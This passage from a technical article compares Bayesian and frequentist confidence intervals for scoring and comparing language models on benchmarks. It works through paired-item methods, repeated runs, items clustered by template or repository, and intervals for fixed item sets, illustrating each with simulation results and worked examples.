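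To get a credible interval for the score difference, an evaluator draws many sets of four probabilities from this posterior, calculates $p_{10}-p_{01}$ for each set, and keeps the middle 95% of the results. With one pseudo-count per cell, the posterior in the running example is $\mathrm{Dirichlet}(27,5,1,1)$, and the interval runs from −0.007 to 0.263.

The probability that B is really the better model needs no simulation. Let $w=p_{10}/(p_{10}+p_{01})$ be the share of discordant items that favor A. Its posterior is $\mathrm{Beta}(b+\alpha,c+\alpha)$, here $\mathrm{Beta}(5,1)$, and B is better if $w$ is below one half:

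$$P(w<\tfrac12)=\int_0^{1/2}5w^4\,dw=\frac{1}{32}\approx0.031$$

Since this is more than 2.5%, the 95% interval includes zero. The items on which the models agree have no effect on this probability.

The usual frequentist test for such data is McNemar's test. Its exact version treats each discordant item as a coin toss and gives the probability of 1/8 calculated earlier, so $p=0.125$. The exact test is conservative, so statisticians often prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.0625. This is exactly twice 0.031, and not by coincidence. With one pseudo-count per cell, the probability that the trailing model is really better equals the chance of at most $c$ heads in $b+c+1$ tosses. Conditioning on the last toss gives

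$$\tfrac12P(X\le c)+\tfrac12P(X\le c-1)=P(X<c)+\tfrac12P(X=c)$$

where $X$ is the number of heads in $b+c$ tosses. The right-hand side is the one-sided mid-p value. So this 95% credible interval excludes zero exactly when the two-sided mid-p value is below 0.05, whatever the counts are.

### Two standard priors, two verdicts

The other standard choice is half a pseudo-count per cell, which is the Jeffreys prior for this table. The posterior for $w$ is then $\mathrm{Beta}(4.5,0.5)$, and the probability that B is better falls to 0.015. The interval runs from 0.013 to 0.268 and excludes zero. An evaluator would therefore report that A is significantly better with this prior, but not with a whole pseudo-count per cell.

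Neither prior is obviously neutral. One pseudo-count per cell makes every set of four cell probabilities equally likely, but it gives each model's score a $\mathrm{Beta}(2,2)$ prior, which puts more weight on scores near 50%. Half a pseudo-count per cell gives each model's score a flat prior, but it puts more weight on tables with some nearly empty cells.

False-positive rates don't settle the choice either. Suppose that the two models are equally good, and that only the first passes 5% of items and only the second passes another 5%. On 30 items, the interval with half a pseudo-count wrongly excludes zero about 3% of the time, and the interval with a whole pseudo-count does so about 1% of the time. Both rates are below the 5% that a 95% interval allows.

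The two analyses agree closely, giving probabilities of 97% and 98.5% that A is better. They lead to opposite verdicts only because the 97.5% cutoff lies between these values. If the Bernstein–von Mises theorem described this benchmark well, choosing between two mild priors would hardly matter. Here the choice halves the probability that B is better, from 3% to 1.5%, so four discordant items are too few for the theorem to be useful.

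The prior matters less as discordant items accumulate. *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*, a software guide, works through an example with 46 pairs, of which 15 favor one side and 6 the other. The probability that the trailing side is really better is 0.026 with one pseudo-count per cell and 0.023 with half a pseudo-count. These probabilities are much closer together than 0.031 and 0.015, although they also happen to fall on opposite sides of 0.025.

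### Three frequentist intervals

Douglas Bonett and Robert Price proposed an interval that adds two imaginary items to the data, one that only A gets right and one that only B gets right. It then applies the CLT formula:

$$\tilde\delta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{n+2}\left[\frac{b+c+2}{n+2}-\tilde\delta^2\right]},\qquad \tilde\delta=\frac{b-c}{n+2}$$

In the running example, $\tilde\delta$ is $4/32=0.125$ and the standard error is 0.073, so the interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.27 and includes zero. This confidence interval uses no prior, but its correction adds pseudo-counts, as a Dirichlet prior does. The difference is that Bonett and Price add them only to the discordant cells.

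Two intervals can use the same pseudo-counts and still differ on whether they include zero. Agresti and Min proposed a confidence interval that adds half a count to each of the four cells, as the Jeffreys prior does, and then uses the CLT formula. It runs from −0.005 to 0.255 and so includes zero, while the Jeffreys credible interval excludes it. The posterior is skewed towards large differences, so its middle 95% lies further to the right than a symmetric interval does.

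The paired version of Newcombe's hybrid score interval also starts from the Wilson intervals for the two models' separate scores. Let $l_A$, $u_A$, $l_B$ and $u_B$ be the ends of those intervals, and let $\phi$ be the estimated correlation between the models' results. The lower end is

$$(\bar s_A-\bar s_B)-\sqrt{(\bar s_A-l_A)^2-2\phi(\bar s_A-l_A)(u_B-\bar s_B)+(u_B-\bar s_B)^2}$$

and the upper end uses $u_A$ and $l_B$ in the same way, with a plus sign before the root. A gets everything right in the running example, so there is no correlation to estimate and $\phi$ is set to zero. The interval runs from −0.006 to 0.297.

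Toshiro Tango's score interval extends Wilson's idea to paired data. For each candidate difference $\delta$, the evaluator finds the four cell probabilities that make the data most likely among those with exactly that difference. The candidate stays in the interval if

$$|b-c-n\delta|\le1.96\sqrt{n\,[\,2\tilde p_{01}+\delta(1-\delta)\,]}$$

where $\tilde p_{01}$ is the B-only probability in that best-fitting set. The result here is 0.005 to 0.297, which just excludes zero. ratesci's *Paired contrasts*, the documentation of a statistics package, recommends a modified version that corrects for skewness and slightly enlarges the variance. The test that goes with it multiplies McNemar's statistic, $(b-c)^2/(b+c)=4$, by $(n-1)/n$. That gives 3.87, and the threshold is 3.84.

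This table compares the methods on the running example. The last column shows the smallest number of discordant items, all favoring the same model, for which each method's interval excludes zero on a 30-item benchmark.

| Method | 95% interval | Zero | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired CLT | 0.010 to 0.257 | excluded | 4 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.033 to 0.267 | excluded | 4 |
| Dirichlet, one pseudo-count per cell | −0.007 to 0.263 | included | 5 |
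| Dirichlet, half a pseudo-count per cell | 0.013 to 0.268 | excluded | 4 |
| Bonett–Price | −0.019 to 0.269 | included | 5 |
| Newcombe | −0.006 to 0.297 | included | 5 |
| Tango | 0.005 to 0.297 | excluded | 4 |

There are Bayesian and frequentist methods on both sides. The exact McNemar test is stricter than any of these intervals and needs six.

Intervals that look alike can have very different coverage. In the earlier case, where A passes everything B passes plus another 5% of items, the CLT interval on 30 items covers the true difference only 78% of the time. The Bonett–Price interval and both Dirichlet intervals cover it more than 99% of the time.

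Evaluation software does not always use these better intervals. The Python library by Chandrahas reports a bootstrap interval alongside each paired test. On the running example, its McNemar test would give $p=0.125$ but its interval would exclude zero, so the two results would conflict. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) also combines exact McNemar tests with bootstrap intervals, and adds Newcombe intervals as a supplement. It uses 1,273 questions, so the choice of interval matters less, except for pairs of models that disagree on only a few questions.

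### The correlated-normal model

Bowyer and colleagues use a different Bayesian model for paired data. It puts flat priors on the two AI models' true scores, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and adds a parameter $\rho$ for how strongly their results are related. Each item produces two hidden normal variables, one for each AI model, with correlation $\rho$. An AI model gets the item right if its variable is above zero, and the variables' means are set so that A and B succeed with probabilities $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. The prior for $\rho$ is a $\mathrm{Beta}(4,2)$ distribution stretched to run from −1 to 1, which gives an 81% chance of a positive correlation. The Dirichlet priors do not favor positive correlations in this way.

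This posterior has no simple formula, so Bowyer and colleagues approximate it by importance sampling:

1. Draw 10,000 values of $(\theta_A,\theta_B,\rho)$ from the prior.
2. For each draw, calculate the four cell probabilities from the bivariate normal distribution.
3. Give the draw a weight equal to the probability of the observed data, $p_{11}^{n_{11}}\,p_{10}^{\,b}\,p_{01}^{\,c}\,p_{00}^{n_{00}}$.
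4. Resample the draws in proportion to their weights, calculate $\theta_A-\theta_B$ for each, and keep the middle 95%.

In their simulations, this method had close to the stated coverage at every size from 3 to 100 items, while the CLT and bootstrap intervals fell far below it on small benchmarks. As in their other main experiments, they drew the true values from the method's own prior, which guarantees good average coverage if the computation is accurate. With other priors for the true scores, the method still approached its stated coverage at least as quickly as the paired CLT interval. With fixed true scores, the two methods performed very similarly when the models were equally good, and the Bayesian method was more reliable when one model was better.

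They recommend the paired method and call the unpaired credible interval a reasonable alternative that is easier to implement. But all the frequentist methods in this comparison were weak. It omitted the Bonett–Price interval, Newcombe's paired interval and Tango's interval.

For the running example, a rough calculation puts the probability that B is better at about 0.02 under this model, so an exactly computed interval would just exclude zero. The published procedure could easily give an interval that includes zero, depending on the random seed. Most of its 10,000 draws have scores that fit the data badly and receive almost no weight, and the rest are equivalent to only about 130 equally weighted draws. The estimate of 0.02 therefore has a simulation error of about 0.01.

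### Arawjo's simulations

Arawjo compared many more paired methods, on both synthetic and real data. The synthetic right-or-wrong benchmarks covered pass rates from 2% to 98%, seven levels of agreement between the models, and true differences of zero, 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations. He added lopsided cases, including one much like the running example, where one model passes everything the other passes plus another 8% of items. For each setting, he generated 300 datasets at several sizes between 15 and 100 items.

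For the real data, he drew small samples from large benchmarks and treated the result on the full benchmark as the true value. One of the two collections had results for six models, most of them small, on each of nine benchmarks. The other had results for 15 models on one benchmark each.

He also reports an interval score, which rewards short intervals and penalizes misses. It is the interval's width plus, for a 95% interval, 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, so lower is better. The results for synthetic right-or-wrong items were:

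| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Interval score | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett–Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 0.278 | 1.2% | 20.4% |
| Bowyer and colleagues, paired | 97.4% | 89.0% | 0.290 | 2.3% | 24.4% |
| Newcombe | 97.8% | 91.0% | 0.293 | 1.6% | 22.9% |
| Tango | 97.1% | 90.3% | 0.304 | 2.3% | 25.8% |
| Bowyer and colleagues, unpaired | 99.0% | 90.7% | 0.322 | 0.7% | 14.6% |
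| Percentile bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 0.387 | 2.3% | 25.6% |

A false positive is an interval that excludes zero when the models are equally good, and power is the share of intervals that exclude zero when one model is better.

Arawjo concludes that Bonett–Price beats the Bayesian paired method on worst-case coverage and false positives. The figures support this, but the margin on small benchmarks is thin. With 300 datasets per setting, an interval with exactly 95% coverage would show about 91% by chance in the worst of several hundred settings. The difference between Bonett–Price's 91.7% and the Bayesian method's 89.0% is therefore not much more than simulation noise. Both false-positive rates are well below 5%, and Bonett–Price's is lower partly because the interval is more conservative, which also reduces its power by four points. On real data, the two interval scores are nearly equal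 (0.351 and 0.352).

The choice also depends on how much worst-case coverage matters. A modified May–Johnson interval had the best interval score, 0.245, with 96.2% average coverage, but Arawjo rejected it because its coverage fell to 80% in one setting.

Ignoring the pairing makes real differences harder to detect. The unpaired credible interval rarely gives a false positive, but it detects a real difference only 14.6% of the time, compared with 24.4% for the paired version.

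In a demonstration with real data, Arawjo ran eight prompts on 120 customer-support tickets, then repeatedly drew 20 tickets and compared all 28 pairs of prompts. The percentile bootstrap intervals contained the true difference 88% of the time. After he widened the intervals to allow for 28 comparisons, at least one bootstrap interval still missed the true difference in about 90% of draws, compared with 0.6% for Bonett–Price. But Bonett–Price's caution also gave it very low power on small samples. It ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws with 20 tickets, compared with 97% with 80 tickets.

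### Why Bowyer's method gets worse with more items

Version 0.2.0 of Arawjo's software package evalstats used Bowyer and colleagues' paired Bayesian method by default for right-or-wrong scores. He has since switched the default to Bonett–Price. In the paper describing the change, he writes that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items. This is strange, because more data should bring a credible interval closer to its stated coverage.

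His results for hypothesis tests show the same pattern earlier. One of them is a Bayesian test for right-or-wrong scores that appears to use the same model. This table compares its false-positive rate on synthetic data with that of the mid-p McNemar test:

| Items | 20 | 30 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian test | 2.1% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| McNemar mid-p | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.2% |

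The mid-p test rejects the null hypothesis exactly when the Dirichlet interval with one pseudo-count per cell excludes zero, so the bottom row also shows how often that credible interval would wrongly exclude zero. This happens less than 5% of the time, so the rising error rate is not a general weakness of Bayesian methods for paired data.

The correlated-normal model does not cause the problem either. Its three parameters match the three free values in a table of four probabilities that sum to 1. Any table with four positive cells corresponds to exactly one choice of $\theta_A$, $\theta_B$ and $\rho$, so the model can represent any such table. Its prior is positive everywhere inside the parameter range. The conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem hold, so the coverage of the exact posterior interval should approach 95%.

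That leaves the computation. As items accumulate, the posterior narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ in each of its three dimensions, while the 10,000 draws remain spread over the whole prior. The share of draws that land where the posterior is concentrated shrinks like $n^{-3/2}$. The usual measure of how many draws are really contributing is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For two models that each score 50%, with $\rho=0.5$, a large-sample approximation gives these values:

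| Items | Effective draws out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 860 |
| 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 4 or 5 |

With 100 effective draws, each 2.5% tail of the posterior depends on two or three draws. If there are only four or five effective draws, the resampled posterior consists of a few repeated values and the interval is usually much too short, so it misses the true difference and excludes zero too often.

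The problem is worse for strong models that fail on the same items. If both score 90% and $\rho=0.9$, only about seven effective draws remain at 125 items, partly because the prior gives such high correlations little weight. Bowyer and colleagues also use an approximate formula for the bivariate normal probabilities and discard draws for which it gives a cell probability of zero or less. This may add an error that collecting more items would not remove.

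Their experiments stopped at 100 items and averaged over a wide range of true scores, so they could easily have missed this. More draws would fix the sampling problem, but a 1,000-item benchmark would need about two million draws to match the accuracy at 30 items. A better sampler would concentrate its draws where the posterior density is high. An evaluator who doesn't need a prior on the correlation can avoid the problem by using the Dirichlet posterior, which can be sampled directly at any benchmark size.

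### Ratings and continuous scores

Some benchmarks grade answers from 1 to 5 or give continuous scores between 0 and 1. The four-cell table does not apply to these scores, but the difference between the two models can still be calculated for each item. The simplest method is Student's t interval on those differences. Arawjo compared it with two alternatives.

The logit-transformed t-interval starts from the fact that a bounded score cannot have symmetric uncertainty near the end of its scale. In the usual version, an evaluator converts the average score $m$ to the log-odds scale, builds the interval there, and converts its ends back:

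$$\log\frac{m}{1-m}\pm t\,\frac{SE}{m(1-m)}$$

If 30 items give an average of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.03, the ordinary t interval runs from 0.89 to 1.01. The transformed interval runs from 0.84 to 0.99, so it stays within the scale and extends further towards the middle to account for the skewness of the scores. When all the scores are identical, the standard error is zero, and Arawjo's version uses the Clopper–Pearson interval instead.

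For a single model's average on a continuous scale, the transformation raises average coverage from 91.4% to 95.1%, and the lowest coverage in any setting from 38% to 90%. It changes little for differences between two models, probably because a difference between similar models lies near the middle of its possible range, where the log-odds curve is almost straight.

The other alternative is Bayesian. It treats the differences as normal with an unknown mean and variance, and uses a normal–inverse-gamma prior, the standard choice for that model. On a scale from 0 to 1, Arawjo's prior amounts to one imaginary observation at the midpoint, 0.5, plus some weak information about the variance. The posterior for the mean is a t distribution, and the interval is

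$$\frac{0.5+n\bar y}{n+1}\pm t_{n+4}\sqrt{\frac{\beta_n}{(2+n/2)(n+1)}}$$

where $\bar y$ is the observed average and $\beta_n$ is half the sum of squared deviations plus two positive terms from the prior. Those terms do the same job as pseudo-counts. If all 30 observations are exactly 0.5, the ordinary t interval has zero width, while this one extends 0.011 to each side.

Ratings are not normally distributed, but here the misspecification does little harm in large samples. The normal model estimates the variance from the data, so the width of its interval for the mean still approaches the correct width.

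These are Arawjo's results for paired differences on synthetic data:

| Scores | Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, 1 to 5 | Normal–inverse-gamma | 95.2% | 87.3% | 0.618 |
| | Logit-transformed t | 95.0% | 89.0% | 0.646 |
| | Student's t | 94.7% | 74.0% | 0.663 |
| Continuous, 0 to 1 | Normal–inverse-gamma | 96.7% | 86.3% | 0.142 |
| | Logit-transformed t | 95.0% | 86.7% | 0.139 |
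| | Student's t | 94.9% | 86.7% | 0.142 |

Arawjo recommends the Bayesian interval for ratings because it is shorter, and the logit-transformed interval for continuous scores. The evidence for the Bayesian interval is weaker than the evidence for his other recommendations. He found no large benchmarks with ratings to test it on, and its worst-case coverage is slightly lower than that of the logit-transformed interval. For right-or-wrong items, he prioritized worst-case coverage over the interval score. If he had applied the same rule to ratings, he would have chosen the frequentist method there too.

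## Repeated runs, related items and unstable scores

The coverage figures given so far for right-or-wrong items assume that each model attempts each item once, that the items are independent draws from one population, and that the grader makes no mistakes. Many evaluations break at least one of these assumptions.

Randomness in a model's answers does not break them, as long as the model attempts each randomly drawn item only once. The trouble starts when the evaluator runs the same item again and counts the second result as new, independent evidence. Several other kinds of instability have different effects:

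| What varies | Effect on a simple interval | What reduces the error |
|---|---|---|
| Items | None, if the draws are independent | More items |
| Runs of the same item | Wrong width, if the evaluator pools the runs | More runs per item |
| Sources of items, such as templates | Too narrow, if few sources supply many items | More sources |
| AI judge | Shifted, if the judge favors one model | Human labels |
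| Prompt, software or model version | Shifted, because every result shares the setting | Tests under other settings |

### A normal posterior with the wrong width

Pooling repeated runs misspecifies the model, because it treats the results as independent when they are not. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that the posterior can still become normal in such cases. Its centre approaches $\theta^*$, the value at which the model best fits the true distribution, but its width can be wrong, and more data does not correct this.

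Two quantities determine the error. Let $V$ be the average curvature of the log-likelihood of one observation at $\theta^*$, and let $J$ be the variance of its slope there. In large samples,

$$\text{posterior variance}\approx\frac{1}{nV},\qquad \text{variance of the estimate}\approx\frac{J}{nV^2}$$

The second expression is called the sandwich covariance because its matrix form places $J$ between two copies of $V^{-1}$. If the model is correct, $V$ and $J$ both equal the Fisher information, so the two variances are equal. Otherwise, the coverage of a 95% credible interval approaches the probability that a standard normal variable lies within $1.96\sqrt{V/J}$ of zero.

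Kleijn and van der Vaart's example is a normal model that fixes the standard deviation at 1. If the true standard deviation is 2, the 95% credible interval for the mean is half as wide as it should be, and its coverage is 67%. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, coverage is above 99.9%. Neither coverage figure depends on the number of observations $n$.

For repeated runs, each item counts as one observation consisting of $R$ results. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two results on the same item. Some items are easier for the model than others, so one success makes another success on that item more likely. For a model that treats all the results as independent,

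$$\frac{J}{V}=1+(R-1)\rho$$

This ratio is the design effect, the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance of the average score. A credible interval from pooled runs is too narrow by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

### Thirty items with sixteen runs each

Suppose a model attempts each of 30 items 16 times, giving 480 results, and the correlation within items is 0.75. The design effect is $1+15\times0.75=12.25$. The 480 results therefore estimate the model's score on the wider population of items about as precisely as $480/12.25\approx39$ independent results would. More runs per item would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent results cannot exceed $30/0.75=40$.

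The pooled 95% interval is 3.5 times too narrow, so its coverage is about 42%. Coverage would also be about 42% with 3,000 items and 16 runs each.

A correlation of 0.75 is realistic. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 language models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. The median correlation was 0.744, and on average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

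Whether pooling makes the interval too narrow depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the model's success probability from item to item, and let $\mu_w$ be the average variance of a single run on a given item. With $N$ items, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)\ \text{for a wider population},\qquad \frac{\mu_w}{NR}\ \text{for these items alone}$$

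The between-item term disappears from the second expression because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same items. Pooling uses $(\sigma_b^2+\mu_w)/(NR)$, which is too small for the first target and too large for the second. If the model scores 80% in the 30-item example, then $\sigma_b^2=0.12$ and $\mu_w=0.04$, and the results are:

| | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wider population of items | 6.4 points | ±12.5 points |
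| Pooled runs | 1.8 points | ±3.6 points |
| These 30 items alone | 0.9 points | ±1.8 points |

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. With five runs per problem, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set. After they allowed for the dependence, 12 of the 15 gaps between neighbours on their leaderboard were not statistically significant.

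For a single model's score on a wider population, the simplest remedy is to average the runs on each item and treat the 30 averages as the data. Extra runs then narrow the interval only a little. In the example, it shrinks from ±14.3 points with one run per item to ±12.5 with 16. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by 14%. However, they tested at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers less random, and averaging over runs would help more if the answers were more random.

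Repetition helps more with paired score differences. Suppose two equally good models both fit the description above, and their success probabilities on the items have a correlation of 0.9. Subtracting their scores removes most of the variation in item difficulty but none of the randomness between runs. Increasing the number of runs per item from one to 16 therefore narrows the interval for the difference from ±11.5 points to ±6.1 points. Pooling the paired differences is still a mistake, and would give coverage of about 65%.

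### Ten robot tasks

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) shows how much the choice of target matters. In this benchmark, language models control a simulated robot on ten household and industrial tasks. A model practices each task for five episodes, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts ten new scenes.

Suppose a model succeeds in 60 of 100 scored episodes, with ten episodes per task. If the episodes were independent, the CLT interval would be 60% plus or minus 10 points. But the ten episodes of a task share its difficulty and the notes from practice, so a model that writes a faulty grasping routine could fail in every scene.

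When the goal is to estimate how well the model would do on other tasks of this kind, the sample is ten tasks. If results within a task have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1+9\times0.3=3.7$, and the 100 episodes carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. With the t multiplier for ten task averages, the interval is about ±21 points. At a correlation of 0.75, it is about ±31 points, which covers most of the scale.

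If the target is the model's success on these ten tasks with these notes, the pooled interval is somewhat wider than necessary, because only the scenes would change in a repeat. A third possible target is its success on the same ten tasks after fresh practice. Ten scenes that depend on one set of notes cannot show how much the notes would vary between practice sessions, and more scenes with the same notes would not help.

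### Many problems from few templates

Different items can also be related. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school mathematics question into a template and fills in different names and numbers. He ran a small language model 64 times on each problem in a large pool. He then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from, and used 16 of the 64 attempts at each problem. The model's score on the whole pool served as the true value.

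| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of score | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, bootstrap of templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, because its formula counts 100 problems however they are related. With ten templates, the score varied more than three times as much as with 100, and the interval contained the true value only about half the time. (Coverage exceeds 95% in the top row because those samples used up a large share of the available templates, which made the score less variable than the formula assumes.)

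The averages in this experiment already account for repeated runs, so the low coverage comes entirely from the shared templates. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74. With ten problems per template, the design effect is about 7.7, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

Other sources matter less. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, and Qiu analyzed 129 public sets of results on it. Differences between repositories accounted for a median of only 3.4% of the variance. Even so, 40 tasks drawn from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 random ones, and when all 40 came from one repository, the ordinary interval's coverage was 83%.

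Items in a group can be highly correlated without sharing a source. Qiu grouped the problems of MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, by subject and difficulty. When the mix of groups changed from draw to draw, coverage was 58%, and the design effect explained the shortfall well. When he kept the mix fixed, the ordinary interval's coverage was 99%. An evaluator should first fix the mix of subjects and difficulty levels, then estimate the correlation for whatever still varies.

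### Clustered standard errors

Clustered standard errors are the usual frequentist remedy, and Miller recommended them for language-model evaluations in 2024. They add up the errors within each source before squaring them, so that errors in the same direction reinforce each other:

$$SE^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{i\in t}(y_i-\bar y)\Big)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of sources, $N$ the number of items and $y_i$ the result on item $i$. This gives roughly the CLT standard error if results within a source are uncorrelated, and a larger one if they are positively correlated.

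The formula needs many sources. With only one source, the deviations from the average sum to zero, so the standard error is zero however much the results vary. With a few, the estimate is too small on average and very uncertain. Qiu's bootstrap of whole repositories fails in the same way. Its coverage was 82% with four repositories, 53% with two and zero with one.

Bowyer and colleagues also found that in small simulated benchmarks, clustered CLT intervals contained the true value less often than they should. They knew of no readily available frequentist method designed for such data, but some exist. Qiu mentions small-sample corrections to the clustered standard error and the wild cluster bootstrap. These help but still depend on the sources in the sample.

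Qiu's remedy is to estimate the correlation from earlier results or a pilot study, then widen the ordinary interval by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$, where $m$ is the number of problems per source. On GSM-Symbolic, with a pilot based on 15 other questions, this raised coverage on the concentrated designs to between 93% and 98%. On SWE-bench, coverage was 94% to 95%, even for tasks from a single repository.

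This worked for average accuracy but not for pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage was 76% with ten templates. The correlation depends on the model as well as the benchmark. Among the SWE-bench results, it ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073, so a value from one model may not suit another.

### Bayesian models for related items

A Bayesian can include the dependence in the probability model. Bowyer and colleagues give each source its own success probability $\theta_t$, drawn from a distribution around the overall true score $\theta$:

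$$\theta\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1,1),\quad d\sim\mathrm{Gamma}(1,1),\quad \theta_t\sim\mathrm{Beta}(d\theta,\,d(1-\theta))$$

The parameter $d$ controls how similar the model's accuracy is across sources. When $d$ is large, all the $\theta_t$ are close to $\theta$, and when it is small, the model does very well on some sources and very badly on others. The correlation between two results from the same source is $1/(1+d)$. Averaging over the unknown $\theta_t$ gives a beta-binomial distribution for the number of right answers per source, which leaves only two unknowns in the posterior, $\theta$ and $d$. Bowyer and colleagues compute this posterior by importance sampling, as they do for paired data.

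In their simulations, only this method had the right coverage at every sample size. But they drew the true values from the method's own prior, which again guaranteed good average coverage.

The prior on $d$ is strongly informative, with a median correlation of 0.59 and only about 2% of its weight on correlations below 0.2. That suits GSM-Symbolic's templates but not SWE-bench's repositories. A correlation of 0.034 requires $d$ to be about 28, and the prior probability of a value that high is less than one in a trillion. A sample of 10,000 draws from this prior would seldom include a correlation below 0.08, so importance sampling would miss the right region. On a benchmark like SWE-bench, the intervals would probably be much too wide unless the evaluator changed the prior.

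*HiBayES*, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, extends the idea to several levels: repeated runs within items, items within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. Such hierarchical models estimate how much the groups vary, and pull the estimate for a group with little data towards the overall average. The institute applied HiBayES to GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, where AI models always solved some tasks and never solved others. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a binomial one, as expected if runs of the same task are related.

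The institute's three demonstrations do not measure coverage because they use real benchmark results, whose true scores are unknown. A hierarchical model meets the theorem's condition of a correct probability model only if it includes the groupings that matter. If the model includes domains but leaves out templates, the interval can still be too narrow.

### When a few sources leave the prior in charge

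The prior on between-source variation matters most when there are few sources, because each source provides only one observation of that variation. Adding more items per source makes each source's average more precise but does not show how different the next source would be.

A simplified case makes this concrete. Suppose that an evaluator knows each source's average almost exactly, and that the averages are normal with an unknown standard deviation $\tau$. Two common priors treat either $\log\tau$ or $\tau$ itself as equally likely to take any value. The first gives Student's t interval with $T-1$ degrees of freedom, and the second gives a wider one with $T-2$. The ratio of their 95% widths depends only on the number of sources:

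| Sources | Width with flat prior on $\tau$ ÷ width with flat prior on $\log\tau$ |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.005 |

Switching between two supposedly neutral priors changes the width of the credible interval fourfold when there are three sources, but makes almost no difference when there are 100, as the Bernstein–von Mises theorem would suggest. The sample size that matters for the theorem is the number of sources, so a benchmark of 3,000 items from three sources has a sample size of only three.

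An informative prior can therefore be valuable when there are few sources, provided that it is based on evidence. A Bayesian could, for example, use the results of Qiu's pilot studies to set a prior on the correlation, and the final interval would then also account for uncertainty about that correlation.

### Intervals for a fixed set of items

Some evaluators care only about the items in the benchmark, for example when they report a score on a published test or track one product on a fixed list of tasks. All the uncertainty then comes from variation between runs, which can't be measured with only one run per item. In the running example, B failed four of 30 items. If it always fails those four and always passes the others, it will score 26 on every run. If it fails every item about one time in eight, another run could easily give 24 or 28.

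*Don't Pass@k* presents a Bayesian method for this target. The method gives each item its own Dirichlet prior with one pseudo-count per outcome, adds the results of the runs, and averages the items' posterior means. For right-or-wrong scores, an item that the model gets right $c$ times in $R$ runs contributes a posterior mean of $(c+1)/(R+2)$. The posterior variance also has an exact formula, so the method needs no simulation.

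Pseudo-counts that are harmless for one score can cause trouble when every item has its own. In the example with 30 items and 16 runs, they add 60 imaginary results, half of them wrong, to 480 real ones. If the model's score on these items is 80%, the posterior mean is on average

$$\frac{16\times0.80+1}{18}\approx0.767$$

and the posterior standard deviation is about 0.012. The typical 95% interval runs from 0.743 to 0.790 and excludes the true score. By a normal approximation, coverage is only about 11%.

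Adding items would lower coverage further, because the posterior mean would stay 3.3 points too low while the interval around it narrowed. The classical Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not apply here because it requires a fixed number of parameters. Adding runs reduces the bias, but coverage is still only about 64% with 80 runs per item. A hierarchical model would avoid most of the problem by estimating the items' prior from all the items together.

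If two models have similar scores on the same items, the prior lowers both by about the same amount, so the bias nearly disappears from the score difference. When both models score 80% in this example, the interval for the difference covers zero more than 99% of the time. The method is therefore much safer for comparing similar models than for reporting either model's score.

Two frequentist methods give guarantees for fixed items without a prior. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) estimate the average over a planned grid of tasks and runs when the evaluator carries out only a random part of it. They prove that an estimate from one run per task can be exactly right without the evaluator being able to certify it, because the unseen runs might have turned out differently. Running some tasks a second time shows how often runs disagree.

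In a test on recorded results from 880 programming tasks with five runs each, Cheng and colleagues sampled one run per task and a second run for 220 randomly chosen tasks, for a total of 1,100 runs. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave narrower intervals on average than choosing 1,100 runs at random from the whole grid of tasks and runs, with a median reduction of 31%. The intervals' guarantee comes from the evaluator's random choice of runs, so it holds even if the results are dependent, but it applies only to the planned grid and not to new tasks.

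*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) constructs intervals for many features of a fixed benchmark at once, such as the share of problems that a model solves at least half the time. The method keeps every distribution of success probabilities across the items that is compatible with the observed counts. Coverage is at least 95% for any number of items and runs, as long as the runs are independent. In the paper's simulations, the usual bootstrap's coverage was too low in 41 of 135 settings.

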